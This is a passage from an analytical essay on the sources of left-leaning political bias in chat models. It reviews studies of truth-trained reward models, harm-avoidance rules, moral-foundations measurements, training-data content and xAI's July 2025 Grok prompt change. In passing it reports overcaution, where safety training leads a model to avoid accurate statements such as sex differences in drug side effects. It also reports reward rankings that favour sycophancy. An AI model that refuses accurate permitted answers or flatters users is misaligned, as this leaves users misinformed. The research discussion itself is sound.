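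Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic says it wants Claude to try to represent several perspectives on political subjects where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". This implies that one answer may be enough where a consensus exists. Claude then has to judge which questions are settled, and that judgment can introduce a lean. Climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the climate, but climate science cannot settle whether the United States should tax carbon. A model that treats the case for the tax as part of the settled science will give a left-coded answer as if it were only reporting a consensus. Moral consensus is even harder to establish, because it varies by country and there is no obvious set of experts to ask.

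Anthropic also tells Claude to give balanced information on politics by default, use neutral terms where possible and generally not volunteer political opinions. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would show little lean on questions of value such as the death penalty. Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, so any lean Claude has on such questions could come from failing to follow the instructions rather than from following them.

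OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) say in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that OpenAI continually adjusts its systems to match it more closely. The relevant principle is "Seek the truth together". According to OpenAI's summary of the February 2025 version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should avoid steering users with an agenda, default to objectivity and help people make their own decisions. The summary doesn't mention a duty to agree with official bodies.

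OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further revision on August 18, 2026, which clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. A user who asks why vaccines cause autism assumes such a premise. To correct it, a model needs a standard for what counts as supported. Since November 2025, the large studies and the federal agency's website have supplied different standards, and an instruction to be objective doesn't specify which one to use.

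These rules count against the version of the reduction claim in which developers deliberately trained their models to follow institutional consensus. Anthropic wrote a rule against following consensus when the evidence points elsewhere, and OpenAI's stated ideal is objectivity. A defender of the claim can reply that a chat model can't run a clinical trial and learns nearly everything it knows about the evidence from text, much of it by researchers or by journalists summarising them. A model told to follow the evidence may therefore end up following researchers most of the time anyway. This reply seems right for technical questions, but it is weaker for questions where researchers have published little or where the disagreement is over values.

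Rules can also encourage distrust, as when xAI instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. A written rule may have less effect than the habits a model learns from pre-training and from raters. To find out whether training for truth moves a model left, researchers have to separate its effect from that of everything else post-training rewards.

### An experiment with true and false statements

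*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to separate the political effect of training for truthfulness from that of training for helpfulness and harmlessness. Earlier work had suggested that models move left during post-training, but the data for that stage is usually meant to improve all three at once. The team therefore trained reward models on truthfulness alone, with no human preference data, and then measured their political lean.

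The reward models were built on Pythia, a family of base models with public pre-training data, in sizes of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each reward model was trained on one of four datasets to score true statements higher than false ones.

| Collection | Content | Example of a true statement | Example of a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions designed to draw out false answers | Saying "Bloody Mary" to a mirror shows you your reflection | It summons Bloody Mary |
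| FEVER | Claims about people and things, based on Wikipedia | Usain Bolt sprints | Usain Bolt is incapable of competing in sports |
| SciQ | School-style science questions | The ozone layer protects the earth from UV radiation | It protects the earth from pollution |
| Generated facts | 4,000 simple statements by GPT-4 and Gemini | Orangutans are great apes | Chameleons cannot change colour |

The team checked several hundred of the generated statements by hand and found that 90 to 95% were objectively true or false, while the rest were more subjective. One statement labeled false gives the world's population as about 6 billion, which was correct around 2000. This is a small example of how a collection of facts records what is known, or officially believed, at one date.

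The team trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of data, repeating each of the twelve combinations five times with different splits of the data. They then used every reward model to score 13,855 pairs of political statements. In a typical pair, one statement favours requiring paid family leave by law and the other favours leaving it to employers. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the pairs, with instructions to keep the two sides similar in style and length. If a reward model had learned only to recognise facts about sprinters and the ozone layer, there would be no obvious reason for it to score either side higher.

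In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size. MIT News' *Study* quotes Jad Kabbara, one of the researchers, as saying that the team was "quite surprised" to find the lean after training on supposedly objective data. If a coin toss had decided each direction, 11 or more of the 12 would lean left about once in 315 attempts. But the 12 tests weren't independent, because they all used the same political statements and the same family of base models. A quirk in either could push all the results the same way.

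The team also tested three publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences. All three scored left-leaning statements higher, and again the larger models leaned further, though the three also differed in training data and methods.

### Two checks on the result

The four collections of facts contained little political content. Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4 draw up political keywords, searched the collections for them and read the matches. About 2% of TruthfulQA had some political content, as did less than 1% of each of the others. SciQ, for example, contained 35 items on climate change. A second search, in which GPT-3.5 classified 1,000 examples from each collection, also found very little. Before training the models, the team removed the political items it had found, so items such as a question about what has caused recent global warming, which would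 be the simplest explanation, cannot account for the 11 out of 12.

Style was harder to rule out. If false statements contained the word "not" more often, and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model could penalise both for the same irrelevant reason. To test this, the team trained a simple classifier on each collection, using only the frequencies of single words and of two- and three-word sequences. Such a classifier has no pre-training and no knowledge of politics, so any lean it shows must come from wording. The classifier's lean resembled that of the Pythia models on the generated facts, where style is probably the best explanation, according to the paper. The leans didn't match on the other three collections, so style of this sort explains at most a minority of the results.

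The classifier could detect only wording that distinguished true from false statements in the training collections. The Pythia models were also trained on a great deal of other text, and the political pairs differ in tone as well as position. In the paper's samples, the left-leaning statement on clean energy promises jobs and a sustainable future, while the right-leaning one says that subsidies distort the market and waste money. On a universal basic income, the left-leaning statement mentions financial security and the right-leaning one mentions dependency. The reward models may have given higher scores to sentences that sounded constructive. That tendency could have come from the other text rather than the collections of facts, in which case the word-frequency check would have missed it.

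The team also had a small Google model classify the statements. On average, it gave the left-leaning ones a 0.81 probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 0.65 probability of being conservative. Some of the right-leaning statements apparently expressed a conservative position in language more typical of the left. Telling a model to match style and length doesn't guarantee that the statements it writes will differ only in their politics, especially if the model has a lean of its own.

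### Which topics leaned left

If the lean came from scientific consensus, it should be largest where scientists agree most and the left accepts their conclusion. Climate change is the obvious candidate. Fulay and colleagues report results by topic, from a regression that predicts each statement's score from the model, the topic and the statement's political side. For any topic *t*, the average advantage of right-leaning statements is

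$$\text{gap}_t = \beta + \gamma_t$$

where β, the main effect, is the gap on a baseline topic, and γ, the interaction, is the difference between topic *t* and that baseline. A negative gap means that left-leaning statements score higher. For the truth-trained models β is −0.050 and for the preference-trained ones it is −0.516, so these numbers have to be added to the published interactions to find out which side each group of models preferred.

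| Topic | Interaction, truth-trained | Total gap, truth-trained | Total gap, preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.182 | −0.232 | −0.669 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.074 | −0.124 | −0.538 |
| Renewable energy | −0.061 | −0.111 | −0.860 |
| Immigration | −0.051 | −0.101 | −0.349 |
| Climate change | −0.016 | −0.066 | −1.371 |
| Animal rights | +0.037 | −0.013 | −1.359 |
| Health care | +0.067 | +0.017 | −0.544 |
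| Taxation | +0.081 | +0.031 | +0.125 |
| Death penalty | +0.201 | +0.151 | −0.483 |

The interaction for climate change is not statistically significant among the truth-trained models, so the lean on climate is about the same as on the baseline topic, and the total gap of −0.066 still favours the left. But climate ranks only sixth of the fifteen topics in the regression. Labour unions rank first by a wide margin, with a gap more than three times as large as the one for climate, and there is no scientific consensus that unions are good comparable to the consensus that emissions cause warming.

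The death penalty fits the consensus explanation even worse. Researchers have not established that executions deter murder, so deference to them would not lead a model to prefer the right-leaning statements, yet the truth-trained models clearly preferred them. On taxation, the models slightly preferred the right-leaning statements. The results on renewable energy and perhaps immigration are more in line with expert opinion, but if those topics count as support for the consensus explanation, unions and the death penalty count against it.

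MIT News and the paper's introduction describe the lean as especially strong on climate, energy and unions, and weakest or reversed on taxes and the death penalty, but this description combines two different patterns. The especially strong lean on climate appears in the preference-trained models, while the reversal on the death penalty appears only in the truth-trained ones. Across the fifteen topics, the correlation between the two sets of gaps is only about 0.16. Fifteen topics are too few for a precise estimate, but if training for truth were the main source of the lean in ordinary reward models, one would expect the two patterns to be more similar.

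The gaps in the truth-trained models are also small. Under the standard formula, a model with a score difference of 0.05 would choose the left-leaning statement about 51% of the time. The truth-trained models would choose it about 56% of the time for a typical pair on unions, but would choose the right-leaning statement about 54% of the time on the death penalty. The preference-trained models would choose the left-leaning statement about 63% of the time at their baseline gap of 0.516, and about 80% of the time on climate. These conversions are rough because they use averages over several models whose scores may not be on the same scale. Still, most of the lean in the preference-trained models seems to come from another source, such as the raters' own preferences or the emphasis on avoiding harm.

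### Why facts about sprinters might affect views on unions

Most of the political statements in the experiment are about what governments or people *should* do. No reference work can confirm that paid leave should be compulsory, so a reward model that only detected truth would have little basis for scoring such a statement. The training evidently changed more than how the models handle facts.

Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who did not take part in the research, suggested to MIT News that language models learn entangled representations, in which the numbers that encode one property of a sentence also help encode others. If accurate statements in pre-training text appear mostly in academic and journalistic writing, and that writing also contains more left-coded opinions than the rest of the data, a base model could encode "sounds like a reliable source" and "sounds left of centre" in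 overlapping ways. Training that rewards accuracy would then strengthen the first and part of the second, even on topics where no expert has established anything.

If this is what happened, the claim that the lean comes down to deference to experts and avoidance of harm would be partly right about what caused the lean but wrong about what predicts it. A user who asked about unions would get a political preference that no expert consensus supports.

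The experiment cannot confirm that account because it did not compare training for truth with other kinds of training. Researchers could repeat it with the labels swapped to reward falsehoods, or with a task unrelated to truth, such as preferring statements about animals to statements about buildings. If swapping the labels produced a rightward lean of about the same size, training for truth would be a convincing explanation. If every version leaned left, the source would more likely be Pythia's pre-training or the wording of the political pairs. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether training for truth produces more or less political lean than training for other goals.

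Applying the result to current chat models requires even more caution. The experiment covered only reward models, not the chat models that developers train with them, and its largest Pythia model is tiny by present standards. The lean usually grew with size, so it might be larger in a modern system, but modern systems also learn from rules like Anthropic's, which call for balanced information on politics. Such rules could counteract the lean, and the experiment included nothing comparable.

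## Harm avoidance as a source of the lean

Harm avoidance is an obvious candidate to explain the part of the lean that Fulay and colleagues' training for truth did not, because developers usually ask raters to reward it. But it is a looser norm than deference to experts, since it covers rules about what a model may write, raters' tastes, and something closer to a moral outlook. Each would affect political answers differently.

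### What the norm consists of

In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) lists their paper among the early work that emphasised honesty and harmlessness, and *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) still names all three qualities as typical reasons for preferring one response to another. Each choice shows only which response was preferred, so nobody can tell from it how much harmlessness counted.

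Published rules are more explicit. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition, since revised) lists minimising harm among its general principles. It turns parts of that principle into "root" rules, which neither users nor business customers can override. One prohibits hateful content about protected groups, defined by characteristics such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability. It covers slurs and insults, but also "any language that demeans or dehumanizes", which leaves more to judgment. Other root rules prohibit praise of violent extremists and require the model to try to prevent imminent harm.

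In OpenAI's examples for its rule on hateful content, the model should refuse to list reasons for putting Christians in camps. It should help a user advertise for a roommate in Brooklyn but leave out the condition "no white people", though "no parents" is acceptable. A parent might be just as hurt by being excluded, so the rule evidently protects particular groups rather than feelings in general. The first edition of the Model Spec, from May 2024, also had a much broader default, to encourage fairness and kindness and discourage hate, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

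Anthropic's constitution applies the norm to many more kinds of behaviour. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) divides the document into 329 behaviours that a language model can score separately. About 60% of them fall under avoiding harm or being helpful. One concerns feedback that is too harsh and another concerns feedback that is too soft, so the constitution doesn't always favour the gentler answer. Raters may still prefer it. When the team gave Google's Gemma 3 12B the whole constitution and had it rank answers, the rankings still rewarded sycophancy, which the constitution discourages.

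Hardly any of this concerns public policy. A model can refuse to help people make bombs without favoring any position on arms control. Harm avoidance can produce a political lean only if it blocks some political answers directly or carries over from the model's own conduct to its recommendations for governments.

### Rules that block more claims on one side

A ban on demeaning protected groups could restrict one political side more than the other if the claims that raters find demeaning are more common on that side. This could happen even though the ban doesn't mention left or right and OpenAI's examples apply it to Christians and white people. In the United States, for instance, people on the right more often say that being transgender is a mental illness. If a model avoids that claim, and the rules allow the left's usual claims about transgender people, its answers on the topic will lean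 left.

A harm-avoidance rule would have only a small effect on the overall lean. Suppose a model would otherwise produce equal numbers of left-coded and right-coded arguments, and the rule blocks 10% of the right-coded ones but only 2% of the left-coded ones. The left-coded share then rises from 50% to 52%. On a topic where the rule blocks 40% of right-coded arguments and 5% of left-coded ones, the share rises to 61%. A lean produced this way should therefore be concentrated on subjects such as race, religion, gender and immigration. The rule can't explain why GPT-5.5 backed single-payer health care and higher taxes on the wealthy in the Washington Post's test. It also doesn't fit the results for the preference-trained reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested. Those models leaned hardly further on LGBTQ+ rights than on the baseline topic, and less far on immigration.

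Sometimes the rule and expert opinion support the same answer. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is harmful. The model should write it, citing major medical bodies, and refusing would violate the spec. The answer leans left, but deference to those bodies could explain it as easily as harm avoidance.

### Care and fairness before loyalty and authority

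A model could also lean left because its training gave preventing harm more weight than other moral considerations. Moral foundations theory offers a way to measure this. The psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek used it in 2009 to explain moral disagreement between American liberals and conservatives. According to the theory, moral judgments draw on several kinds of intuition:

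- care, which includes compassion and a dislike of others' pain
- fairness, which concerns justice and rights
- loyalty to one's group
- authority, which includes respect for leaders and traditions
- purity, or sanctity, which has its roots in disgust at contamination.

Researchers later added liberty to the five original moral foundations. Liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the original five more equally. Conservatives still value care, but they balance it against more concerns.

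Developers train chat models to be kind and to treat people equally, but they have little reason to reward patriotism or piety. A model could acquire a liberal moral profile because its training rewarded two moral foundations and mostly ignored the others.

Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, looked for such a profile in seven models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4, DeepSeek R1, and one each from Mistral and Perplexity. They asked each model to rank the five foundations by their importance "in your ethical logic". They also asked each model what percentage of its ethical calculations it would allocate to each foundation, and how that allocation compared with typical human reasoning. All seven ranked care first and fairness second. Purity came third in four models and loyalty in the other three.

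These rankings are the models' descriptions of themselves, and Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that models have a limited ability to explain how they reach their answers. Gemini called care "a core directive in my programming", but a model can produce such a sentence from text about chat models, without access to its own training. Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek also all ranked the foundations in the order the paper lists them (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). If the prompts used the same order, some of the agreement may come from the models repeating the list.

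The team did check a different set of self-reports, in which the seven models estimated how far fine-tuning, the later stage of their training, had moved them politically. The average estimate was 11% to the left. The team then gave twelve political scales to the base model Llama 3.1 8B and to the chat model made from it, and again found a difference of 11%. The matching averages are weak evidence that models can describe their own training, because one scale, on sexism, moved by 95%, and without it the average shift is only about 3%. Meta's newer Llama 4 also estimated that fine-tuning had moved it slightly to the right, whereas Llama 3.1 had moved left.

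Even if the rankings are accurate, they can't explain why some models lean more than others, because all seven models put care and fairness at the top. Gemini still showed no measurable lean on the political scales, while GPT-4o and Perplexity leaned the most. The difference might come from how much more weight each model gives to care than ordinary people do, which a ranking doesn't measure.

### Ratings of other people's behaviour

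Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, made that comparison by asking models to judge behaviour rather than describe themselves. He gave 21 models from six companies 116 short scenarios, most of which violate one particular foundation. In a care scenario, a teenager laughs at an amputee on the subway. In a loyalty scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year, and in an authority scenario a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders. The models rated each act from 0, not at all wrong, to 4, extremely wrong. A nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated the same scenarios for an earlier study. For each foundation *f*, Kirgis calculated

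$$\Delta_f = \frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{q}\left(s_q - h_q\right)$$

where *s* is the model's rating of scenario *q*, *h* is the average human rating, and *n* is the number of scenarios for that foundation. A positive result means that the model is more severe than people are.

On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. This is the liberal pattern, and it is better evidence than a model's description of its own ethics, which may be flattering. The differences were a matter of degree, since models and people ranked the kinds of violation in roughly the same order.

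The largest difference was on loyalty, and harm avoidance may not have caused it. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers reward directly. The employee in the scenario is disloyal partly because he is candid. If this is right, some of the models' liberal profile comes from training them to be honest rather than harmless.

Kirgis's results also fit the theory imperfectly. Models that were severe about care tended to be severe about authority and sanctity too, but not especially about fairness. He thinks this is because all the companies want to prevent toxic output. A high score on care may then reflect general strictness more than a liberal outlook.

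The differences between companies don't match the political results well either. The larger and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were far from the human average, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to it. But American readers in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found Google's answers close to neutral and xAI's the second most slanted to the left. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different models, but a liberal moral profile evidently doesn't guarantee a noticeable political lean.

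It is also unclear whether any such profile comes from training against harm. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers could read moral foundations from a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing text), particularly in its middle layers. This suggests that models may learn moral categories from ordinary text, so an emphasis on care could predate post-training. The paper also cites an earlier finding that larger models match human moral and political values more closely, which is the opposite of what Kirgis found.

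One result favours harm avoidance as an explanation. Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained on human preferences leaned about as far left on animal rights as on climate change, while those trained on truthfulness data showed almost no lean on animal rights. Concern about suffering would produce this difference more naturally than deference to experts would.

### When wariness of bigotry spreads

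The critic who reran the Washington Post's test suggests another explanation, that the lean results from companies protecting their reputations. Google got awkward headlines when Gemini generated images of Black Nazis, but in the critic's view xAI permanently lost the interest of many potential customers when Grok praised Hitler. Companies therefore train hardest against bigotry like Grok's. On the web, the most recognisable forms of this bigotry, such as racial slurs and threats against minorities, come mostly from the far right and often appear near praise for Donald Trump or links to mainstream conservative sites, whereas far-left calls for violence seldom appear beside praise for Kamala Harris. A model trained to avoid the bigotry may therefore also tend to avoid ordinary conservative positions.

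Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the texts praising one party's politicians also contain bigoted abuse, compared with 2% for the other party. A classifier that could detect only whom a text praised would rate abuse as five times as likely for the first party, so it would penalise even polite praise of that party's politicians. A classifier that could recognise the abuse itself would not need to rely on the politician's name. The penalty should therefore fade as models get better at distinguishing slurs from policy positions, provided that their training includes enough conservative text without abuse.

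*DART* (2026) describes a conflict between accuracy and "safe" behaviour when a model denies all differences between groups, including real ones. A model trained to avoid sexism might avoid accurate generalisations about men and women as well as unfair ones. For example, it might refuse to say that a drug's side effects differ between men and women, even when they do and the difference matters for safe treatment.

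Political preferences can also spread between topics. Gaebler and colleagues trained models to favour conservative or liberal arguments on 18 groups of issues, and the models' answers also shifted on seven other groups, including abortion, guns and religion. But that training rewarded openly political arguments. For the critic's hypothesis to hold, training models to avoid slurs would have to change their answers on much less closely related topics, such as corporate tax. Fulay and colleagues' preference-trained models slightly preferred the right-leaning statements on taxation, which a general aversion to conservative positions would not produce. The critic also gives no measurements of how often abuse and ordinary conservative opinion occur together.

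Of the three explanations, only over-generalisation requires no political judgment by anyone, because training against racial slurs is something most people in both parties would approve of. People who write a rule against hate speech, however, have to decide which groups it protects and what counts as demeaning them. Rewarding care more than loyalty also favours values that American liberals emphasise more than conservatives do, even if the developer never thinks about politics.

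Yet over-generalisation is also the explanation closest to a learned aversion to one side. The model would treat a conservative position worse because it appears alongside harmful content in the training data, even when the position harms nobody. That would count as partisan ideology, even though training to avoid harm had caused it.

### Assisted dying

All three explanations assume that avoiding harm tends to favour the left. On some questions it can favour either side, depending on which harm a model focuses on. In the United States, Democrats generally support legal assisted dying more than Republicans do, so supporting it is seen as a left-leaning position. Avoiding harm could lead a model to support legalisation to spare incurable patients pain, or to oppose it to protect elderly or disabled people who might choose death because they feel like a burden.

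Refusal rules could favour the right-coded answer too. One of OpenAI's examples of harmful assistance is giving instructions for self-harm. A model that generalised from this might be wary of any law that helps people end their lives. The spec also tells models to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. Applied to legislation, this default would favour keeping a country's existing laws.

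Suppose that 1,000 people a year would use a new law. For 980 of them it would end suffering that they wanted to escape, but the other 20 would have gone on living if nobody had put pressure on them. Count the suffering of each of the 980 as one unit of harm and each unwanted death as *w* units. Legalisation then causes less harm than a ban if

$$20w < 980, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w < 49$$

If the law led to 40 unwanted deaths instead of 20, the threshold would fall to 24. An instruction to minimise harm doesn't specify the value of *w*, and the number of unwanted deaths is uncertain. Two models could therefore follow the instruction equally faithfully and still disagree about the law. If nearly all models took the left-coded side, harm avoidance alone would not explain it, because something else must have determined how they weighed the harms.

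### The search for a direct test

Fulay and colleagues trained models on truthfulness data and then tested their politics. Nobody seems to have published the same experiment using harmlessness data alone, so the claim that harm avoidance contributes to the lean has not been tested as directly as the claim about truthfulness.

Researchers could use existing materials to test whether harm avoidance contributes to the lean. PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset, contains pairs of responses with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. *DART* describes Safe RLHF, a method that trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. A researcher could remove the political items from the harm data, train only the harm-scoring model, and have it score matched left-leaning and right-leaning statements.

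That experiment would need a comparison group. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) finds that further training can change a model's score on the Political Compass, but that the political content of the training data makes no difference. A shift after harmlessness training might therefore come from the extra training itself. But content does matter in some cases. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) moved Llama 3 8B in either direction with preference data chosen for its politics. A second copy of the model, trained for equally long on unrelated data, would help separate the effect of content from the effect of extra training.

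The closest existing evidence comes from Gaebler and colleagues, who varied the rewards for politics and helpfulness independently in three models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Leaving out some scaling constants, the reward for an answer was

$$r' = r_0 + \frac{\lambda}{2}(R - L) + \eta\,(h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + h_4)$$

Here r₀ is the starting reward, which the team estimated from rankings based on Anthropic's constitution. R and L measure how fully the answer develops conservative and liberal arguments, and the four *h* terms score different kinds of helpfulness. The team chose values for λ and η, picked the highest-scoring candidate answer for each prompt, and trained the model on those answers. The team then used GPT-5.6 Luna to judge the political lean and harmfulness of the trained model's answers.

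Raising η made the models more helpful but also more likely to assist with harmful requests. If harm avoidance caused their left lean, this should have moved them to the right, but some models became more liberal, especially Gemma when λ strongly favoured conservative arguments. Changing λ had little effect on harmfulness. Political lean and refusal of harmful requests were therefore largely separable in these models, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the harm explanation.

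This evidence is weak, because the team never changed the weights on the harm items. One of the four helpfulness items was "care grounded in the user's situation", so raising η also rewarded a form of care. The result for Gemma may also have a more mechanical cause. When helpfulness earns more reward, the bonus for conservative arguments has less influence on which answers the team selects, and the model may move back towards its usual position. A better test would lower the weights on the harm items and leave the helpfulness weights unchanged.

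## What training stages and changed instructions show

Comparing a model before and after post-training can narrow down the causes of its political lean, because developers teach harm avoidance mostly in post-training, whereas a model could pick up deference to experts from its pre-training text. If the base model already leans left, training against harm can't be the only cause, and if only the chat model does, the pre-training text isn't enough to explain it. Researchers can also look at what happens when a company weakens these norms after training through a system prompt, as xAI did with Grok in July 2025.

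### Base models and chat models

An early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), compared the spread of each model's answers to US opinion surveys with the spread among various groups of Americans. It tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four of them base models and five with some post-training. Post-training tended to make the models less representative of the whole population and moved them towards the views of people who were more liberal, better educated and wealthier.

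That shift fits more than one explanation. A model trained to defer to experts would probably come to resemble educated people, but so would a model that absorbed the personal opinions of educated, liberal raters.

Rozado compared newer models in four ways. He compared their wording with that of members of Congress, had a language model classify their policy recommendations and rate the tone of their text about 290 public figures, and gave them three political quizzes. The base models scored near the centre on the quizzes but leaned mildly left on the other three measures. In the combined index, every base model leaned less than the least biased of 20 chat models. Post-training seems to strengthen a lean that base models already have.

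Post-training can apparently also reduce a political lean. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash leaned furthest left of the 20 chat models Rozado tested, but a later Gemini model was the most balanced in the Washington Post's test. The two tests used different methods, but Google probably changed something after pre-training.

Rozado warns that base models are hard to question, because they often answer incoherently, and that their mild scores may be an artefact of this. Suppose a model answers according to its real lean *L* on a share *c* of the questions and at random on the rest. Then

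$$L_{\text{measured}} = c \cdot L$$

If a base model has a real lean of 40 points but answers coherently only a quarter of the time, its measured lean will be 10 points. If post-training made all its answers coherent and changed nothing else, the measured lean would rise to 40. This could explain some of the apparent effect of post-training.

Some models answer almost every question the same way. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of OLMo, an openly documented model, answered "no" to all 1,222 questions, so its score on a quiz would depend entirely on how often "no" counted as the left-leaning answer. The chat version still said "no" 1,156 times. The base version of Llama 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with a standard deviation of only 9 points, so it hardly distinguished one question from another.

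Noise can also distort comparisons between models and groups of people, because random answers most resemble those of the most evenly divided group. The finding that post-training moves models left is plausible and supported by different methods, but the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

### The political content of the training text

Researchers can examine a model's training data instead of questioning the base model. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of three open models, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English documents. Two language models sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. On average, 5.4% of the pre-training documents and 2.46% of the post-training documents leaned left or right.

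The team also compared the positions in each collection with those of the model trained on it. The last column below gives the correlation across eight policy issues.

| Training text | Stage and model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
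| Dolmino 3 | Late pre-training, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pre-training, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Example conversations | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference data | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The six collections average about three left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, but the ratio differs greatly by stage, averaging about 2 in pre-training and more than 5 in post-training. The true ratios may be higher, because when the classifier was tested on news articles labelled by people, it recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. A separate count by news outlet, made without the classifier, also found more left-leaning than right-leaning sources in three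 of the pre-training collections.

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' positions using 239 statements from voting advice tools in seven European countries. They varied the wording and repeated each prompt, collecting 2,160 answers per statement. Every version of OLMo 3, including the base model, took the same side on each issue, and post-training changed only how strongly. This suggests that the lean starts in pre-training. The result for Pythia is weaker, and many of its answers were invalid, a common problem with base models.

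The correlations are less informative than they look, even apart from the fact that they rest on eight issues. Some of the issues, such as a larger welfare state, are left-coded, and others, such as restricting migration, are right-coded. Any left-leaning model will therefore correlate with any left-leaning collection. Suppose both score about +0.5 on four left-coded issues and −0.5 on four right-coded ones, with unrelated variation of 0.2 around those averages. The expected correlation is

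$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.86$$

even though the data would not predict at all which left-coded policy the model supports most.

The four pre-training collections also correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model that correlates at 0.91 with its own collection must correlate at 0.76 or more with another that it wasn't trained on. The figures are consistent with models copying their data, but they don't rule out that something else pushed both to the left. Ceron and colleagues describe the relationship as a correlation and don't claim that changing the data would change the model.

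### Copying as a rival to the norms, and as a way to learn them

If a model repeats the most common opinions in its training text, neither deference to experts nor avoidance of harm is needed to explain its lean. A model that picked one politically engaged document from Dolma 3 at random and took its side would lean left 64% of the time. With OLMo 3's example conversations, the figure would be 86%.

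If the lean comes from copying rather than from the norms, it should follow the balance of the training text on each issue, whether or not experts have a view or anyone could get hurt. The results on law and order offer some support. In most cases, both the training text and the models' answers showed only a weak preference on that issue, although a norm against harm might be expected to favour milder punishment. Copying would also make a model treat the middle of its training text as the political centre. This fits a result in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), in which models treated their default position as centrist while their answers to individual statements placed them on the libertarian left.

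But a model learns the norms themselves from text. It learns what climate scientists think from documents that report their conclusions, and a survey like Ceron's may well count those documents as left-leaning. In that case, copying the documents and learning the consensus are the same process. A model also learns from text which remarks people find cruel, long before any rater rewards it for avoiding them.

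Researchers could test whether the lean comes from deference or from copying opinions by removing partisan opinion pieces from a text collection, keeping the research papers and reference works, and training a new model on what remains. Most of the lean should survive if it came from deference, and it should shrink if it came from copying opinions. Nobody seems to have done this at scale. However, *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* cites 2023 work by Shangbin Feng and colleagues showing that political bias in pre-training text carries over into what models do on later tasks.

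A small amount of slanted text in post-training is enough to give a model a broad political lean. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers in dry academic prose. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Its answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. So a developer could give a model a general lean by training it on slanted answers about one subject, without training it to defer to experts or avoid harm.

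A third set of answers, which the team meant to be balanced, also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. The most likely reason is that the original model was already to the left of what the team considered balanced.

Not all of the change was ideological. The team scored how extreme the models' answers were, from 0 to 1, on prompts that invited hard-right or hard-left views. After training on right-leaning economics, the score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on the hard-right prompts and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the hard-left ones. The training evidently weakened the model's restraint in general, so an experiment meant to change only a model's politics can also change its harm avoidance.

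### Grok in July 2025

xAI provided something like a natural experiment when it changed Grok's system prompt over the July 4 weekend. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, the company told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". It also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were substantiated. The instruction about the media weakens deference to one kind of institution, the established press, and the one about political incorrectness weakens harm avoidance. If those norms cause the lean, Grok should have moved to the right.

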